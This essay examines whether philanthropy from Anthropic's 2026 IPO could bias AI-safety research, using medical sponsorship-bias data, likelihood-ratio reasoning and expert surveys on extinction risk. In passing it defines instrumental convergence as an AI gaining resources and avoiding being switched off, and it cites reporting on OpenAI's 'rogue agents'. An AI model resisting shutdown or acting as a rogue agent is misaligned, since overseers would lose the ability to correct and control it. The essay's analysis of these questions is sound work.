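Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They sold for $83 in the IPO and closed the first day at $97.17, valuing the company at $1.27 trillion (Cameron 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. It also matches employees' gifts of shares with its own shares. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes the resulting expense, which the company disclosed to prospective investors before the IPO.

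Estimates of the money have grown quickly:

| Date | Source | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Transformer | Anthropic founders' pledges, at a $380 billion valuation | $37.8 billion |
| May 2026 | Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe | Anthropic's founders and employees, and the OpenAI Foundation | $370 billion, or $37 billion a year |
| November 2026 | Associated Press | Anthropic founders' pledges, at the IPO price | $112 billion |

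The Associated Press figure comes from *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). For the yearly figure, Ransohoff assumes donors spend a tenth of their assets each year. Berger rounded the result to about $40 billion and told Smith that this would equal four or five Gates Foundations but would be less than 10% of all American philanthropy.

These sums are not forecasts of spending on AI risk. Many donors will prefer global health or animal welfare, the founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and most employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. But a small part of the money would be enough to change the field. If the founders gave away a tenth of their $112 billion each year, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient, its largest funder, expects to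 commit in 2026.

The field's income would then rise and fall with the value of the companies it studies. Cameron reports that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and 1.1 billion shares or similar awards. A one-dollar change in the share price therefore changes their combined wealth by about $2.9 billion.

The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes from this that if AI shares fall sharply, money for examining AI will shrink just as the need for examining it grows. That is true if the shares fall because of a serious accident, but the need may shrink too if they fall because AI has stopped improving.

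### Would the new donors protect Anthropic?

People on the EA Forum have argued since late 2025 about how this money will affect research. One commenter, whom Transformer quotes, expects donors from AI companies to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Another thinks the money will fund large numbers of technical researchers who work alongside AI companies, and that almost none of it will go to people who want to shut those companies down. This can happen without anyone ordering it, because people who think Anthropic shouldn't exist rarely take jobs there. Its employees are therefore likely to disagree with groups such as PauseAI before they have any money to give.

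Others replied that thousands of employees won't all give alike, and that some are critical of their employer. Governments and older foundations are also paying for more AI safety work. The person who made the most careful case for bias agreed that these could dilute it, and offered predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits.
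- Groups that recommend binding limits on AI will grow more slowly than the rest of the field.
- METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds government or other non-industry money.

The same person would admit being wrong if more than half the field's money came from outside the industry and its findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. That is an unusually clear test for a debate about bias. Slower growth among groups that want binding limits would be ambiguous evidence, since they might just be less effective, but it would at least show where the money had gone.

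METR has tried to protect its independence by refusing money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies, while MIRI and the Center for AI Safety have no published policy on gifts from the companies' staff, according to Transformer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer who owns no shares could still depend on donations from people who do. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits that might do this reviewing.

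Smith told Berger that some people see Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger replied, adding that he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of Coefficient's money so far has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, which supports his answer. But Karnofsky, who helped found Coefficient, now works at Anthropic, and Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two main organisations likely to handle the new giving. Berger said he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's donors would give. If they come to supply most of Coefficient's AI budget, he will need to support his answer with something better than its past income, such as grants to people who want Anthropic to stop.

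Once donors can sell their Anthropic shares, they could weaken the link between their funding and the share price by diversifying their investments and setting aside several years of funding at once. A bad year for AI companies then wouldn't close the institutes that study them. Selling the shares wouldn't change the donors' beliefs about the company or their friendships.

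## How strong is the inference from funding to motivated justification?

Medical researchers have measured how often a study's conclusions suit the company that paid for it, which gives a benchmark for how suspicious to be of other funders. The fullest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The reviewers collected 75 papers that had each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors, and pooled the figures where they could.

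They report the differences as risk ratios. Each is the share of industry studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome, so 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
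| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

Suppose that 60 of every 100 independently funded studies favour the product. A ratio of 1.34 means that about 80 of every 100 industry-funded studies do. If sponsorship caused the whole difference, it accounts for 20 of those 80 favourable conclusions, or a quarter. The confidence interval puts the share between about a sixth and a third. The other three quarters would have been favourable anyway. So even in a field with a well-documented bias, knowing who funded a study is a reason to trust its conclusion somewhat less, but a poor reason to assume the conclusion is wrong.

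Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry studies and others in most of the standard safeguards against bias, and industry studies more often reported adequate blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received the treatment. But the conclusions of industry studies agreed with their results less often, with a risk ratio of 0.83. Sponsors can also influence how the question is framed, how the data are analyzed and which results are published, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), and a checklist of methods can miss most of this.

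More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders.

The pattern has exceptions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pools animal experiments on drugs that lower cholesterol. The studies without industry funding showed larger benefits, possibly because a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs accurate results. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry studies had conclusions favourable to the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

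### Where the comparison with medicine holds

Several of these influences can also occur outside laboratory research. A philosopher with a grant can ask the question that interests the donor, leave a weak argument unpublished, or state a conclusion more firmly than the reasoning allows.

Review articles are closer to philosophy than trials are, because their authors choose and interpret other people's evidence. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compares reviews of whether artificial sweeteners affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with only one of the 23 that had no industry money or did not declare a funder. The risk ratio is about 17, but with only four sponsored reviews the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 127. The result suggests that bias may be greater where authors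 rely more on judgement, as they do in philosophy.

But a drug company makes money when a trial favors its drug, whereas Tallinn and Moskovitz don't sell more of anything when a philosopher concludes that future people matter as much as present ones. Their shares in Anthropic gave them a financial interest in AI, but only after they had begun funding work on AI risk.

Philosophy also lacks a comparison group. Reviewers can compare industry-funded and independent trials of similar drugs, but nobody has counted how often philosophers with and without donors' money reach longtermist conclusions on the same question. Without that count, applying medicine's figure of 1.34 to longtermism would be a guess.

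Readers of a company-funded trial have to trust the company about data in its files, while readers of a philosophical argument have the whole argument in front of them. But a trial can produce a result its sponsor doesn't want, because the sponsor can't control whether patients recover. A philosopher who dislikes where an argument is heading, however, can keep adjusting its premises, and readers will see only the final version.

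### How far should the evidence move a reader?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the hypothesis.

The hypothesis is that longtermists fitted their conclusions to donors' wishes, knowingly or not. The percentages below are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

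This estimate starts with a 30% chance that the field's conclusions were made to please technology donors. The first piece of evidence is that such donors funded the field. That is very likely if the hypothesis is true, say 95%, but also fairly likely if it is false, say 70%, since rich programmers might find an argument about dangerous computers interesting anyway. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 70, or about 1.36.

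In a hypothetical set of 1,000 fields like this one, researchers fitted their conclusions to donors' wishes in 300 and did not in the other 700. Technology donors fund 285 of the 300 and 490 of the 700, or 775 fields in all. Researchers fitted their conclusions in 285 of those 775 fields. Knowing that a field has technology donors therefore raises the probability of fitted conclusions from 30% to 37%, an increase of only seven percentage points.

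Further evidence could move it much more, depending on what it is. Each row of this table starts again from 37%.

| Further evidence | Probability if conclusions were fitted | Probability if they weren't | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' conclusions followed donors' wishes | 60% | 20% | 3 | 64% |
| Researchers' topics followed donors' wishes | 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 38% |
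| A thorough search finds no conclusions that followed | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 23% |
| A search that would catch half of such cases finds none | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 31% |

Topics barely matter because researchers often follow the money to a new subject just to keep a salary.

The actual record is closest to the last row. When Good Ventures dropped some causes and FTX collapsed, projects ended but conclusions didn't visibly change. Nobody has searched thoroughly, though. On these numbers, a reader who started at 30% and accounted for both the funding and this incomplete search would end at 31%.

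Critics could reasonably replace the 70% with, say, 20% if they think technology donors would rarely have supported such a field unless its conclusions had been made to suit them. The funding alone would then raise the probability from 30% to 67%. Defenders would cite Tallinn's year of reading and Tuna's slow conversion as reasons to keep the figure high. The dispute is largely about how likely these donors were to fund this work anyway, so a longer list of grants won't settle it.

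A longer list of funders can also mislead, because the funders aren't independent pieces of evidence. Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried moved in overlapping circles, and some gave to the same institutions, so once we know that the field attracted two of them, a third and a fourth are much less surprising. Someone who treated the four as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.36, would go from 30% to 59%, which is too large an increase.

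### Hinton and Bengio

Suspicion would be much stronger if only people who lived on donors' money took AI risk seriously. Agreement from anyone else therefore matters, but only if they didn't simply pick up the opinion from the funded field. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) provides an extreme example of agreement that isn't independent. It reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers, but the models learned from much of the same text, including the field's own writings, so their answers together are little more evidence than one model's answer. People can also repeat one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for the same reason.

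Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known scientists to have taken up the warning about AI risk. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks that they had begun decades earlier. Neither needed a donor to have a career. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Hinton left Google that year to speak freely. He traced his alarm to a point from his own field, that digital networks, unlike brains, can copy what they learn directly to one another.

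Bengio had some ties to the funded network. Open Philanthropy gave his Montreal institute $2.4 million for AI safety research in 2017, and Tallinn was among the first donors to LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. But Bengio voiced his alarm publicly six years after the first grant and within months of ChatGPT's release, so the new models explain the timing better than the money does.

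Yann LeCun, the third winner of the same award, has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe people out. For much of that time he worked for Meta, which had its own interests. The views of three eminent people don't show what the rest of the profession thinks, and donors were among the first to pay for research into that question.

### Who paid for the surveys?

The early surveys came from inside the funded field. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, so people who already had a stake in the subject worded the questions.

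The most cited survey since then has similar backing. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey, and Grace and colleagues thank Tallinn, MacAskill and Berger in the acknowledgements. Depending on the question, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

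Donors funded the survey by Grace and colleagues but didn't choose the respondents, which protects it from the kind of selection that could fill an institute with people who already believe in AI risk. The survey invited everyone who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, and 15% replied. Only about 10% of those who replied had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so most weren't specialists in AI risk.

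The survey's wording is easier to criticise. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions specified no mechanism for human extinction. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers believe in the danger. Van Erven's worry has some support, because small changes in wording can greatly change such estimates. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study in which the public's answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question.

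The earlier survey rounds provide a rough test of whether donors' money changed researchers' opinions. Donors greatly increased their spending on AI risk between 2016 and 2023, but researchers' median estimate of the probability of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%. The average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, the year the two open letters about AI risk came out. Support for giving safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, but improvements in AI could explain that as easily as publicity could. If donors were trying to raise researchers' estimates of the danger, they had little visible success.

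### A survey by sceptics of the AI safety field

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, who work in a University College London department that studies science and society, think the AI safety field has given speculative dangers too much priority. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they asked researchers in mid-2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation.

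They present this as a corrective to the AI safety field, but it contradicts Grace and colleagues' findings less than it seems to. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already here.

The 3% is also a narrow category. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and general safety separately. All five categories together come to 12%, still a small minority, and the true share of respondents is probably lower because one answer could fall into several categories. The sample is also limited, since the 4,260 responses they analysed came from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%.

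Each team found more support for the view it had started with, and much of the difference comes from the questions they asked. Asking people for a probability of extinction will produce numbers that sound alarming, whereas unlikely dangers will all look unimportant if people can name only one worry.

### Had the respondents met the arguments?

Most researchers' opinions don't settle whether the arguments are sound. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This idea, that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off, is central to the case that Bostrom and others make. Field carried out the survey during a Cambridge fellowship that trains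 people to work on AI risk, so it too came from inside the field.

The 21% figure weakens arguments on both sides. If most experts have never encountered one of the field's central ideas, the funded literature can't be the direct source of their concern, but their lack of greater concern can't show that the idea is wrong either. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of extremely bad outcomes. The arguments may persuade those who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

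The second possibility is serious. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk, before hearing any speakers, was around 50%, ten times that of AI researchers who had answered a similar question. People who choose to attend such an event are a poor guide to what everyone else would think after attending one.

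*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes both kinds of influence. Academics at a 2017 gathering in Asilomar, California, were averse to speculation about advanced AI because earlier researchers had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much. By October 2026, when the researcher attended an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, AI could do so much that "not much speculation is needed". Non-profits brought the researcher into the discussion, but progress in AI seems to have done more to make the subject respectable.

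Wider opinion has probably shifted as well. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten respondents to the 2024 University College London survey rejected developing AI as quickly as possible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The three questions differ, and people could want a slowdown to protect jobs, so these figures don't show how belief in extinction risk has changed.

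Some of the people calling for caution now work at leading AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of these companies, warns that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. Philanthropists don't pay their salaries, but some may have trained on donor-funded programmes, and their employers have interests of their own.

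### Informed sceptics

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor know the arguments for AI risk, so their skepticism is harder to dismiss than that of researchers who have never encountered them. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compared AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They expected businesses and institutions to adopt AI gradually, leaving people time to find and fix problems, and they doubted that policy should be based on the prospect of a sudden leap to uncontrollable superintelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues borrow the essay's sense of "normal" to describe how most researchers see AI.

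Narayanan and Kapoor know the case for AI risk well and still reject important parts of it, which counts against the claim that the arguments convince everyone who studies them. But they also have reputations to protect, since they published a book called *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. A critic who discounts Bostrom because of his funding should apply the same scrutiny to Narayanan and Kapoor.

Informed people outside the donors' circle therefore disagree, as one would expect if the question were difficult. This disagreement makes it harder to believe that concern about AI exists only because donors paid for it. It is weaker evidence about longtermism, because the computer scientists in these surveys were not asked how much future generations matter.

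### The genetic fallacy

Suppose letters came to light showing that Ord had raised his estimate of AI risk, 1 in 10, to please a donor. Readers should then stop relying on the estimate, because it rests on his judgement and they can't check how he reached it. But they could still check Bostrom's calculation of the lives lost to extinction, whoever had paid for it, by asking whether people could settle the galaxy and whether a life that never begins is a loss. Rejecting the calculation because of who funded it would be an example of the genetic fallacy. A suspect origin is a good reason to trust an author's word less and to examine the premises more carefully, but it can't refute an argument that anyone can inspect. It also doesn't prove that a claim resting on trust is false, so discarding Ord's estimate would give readers no new reason to think the danger is small.
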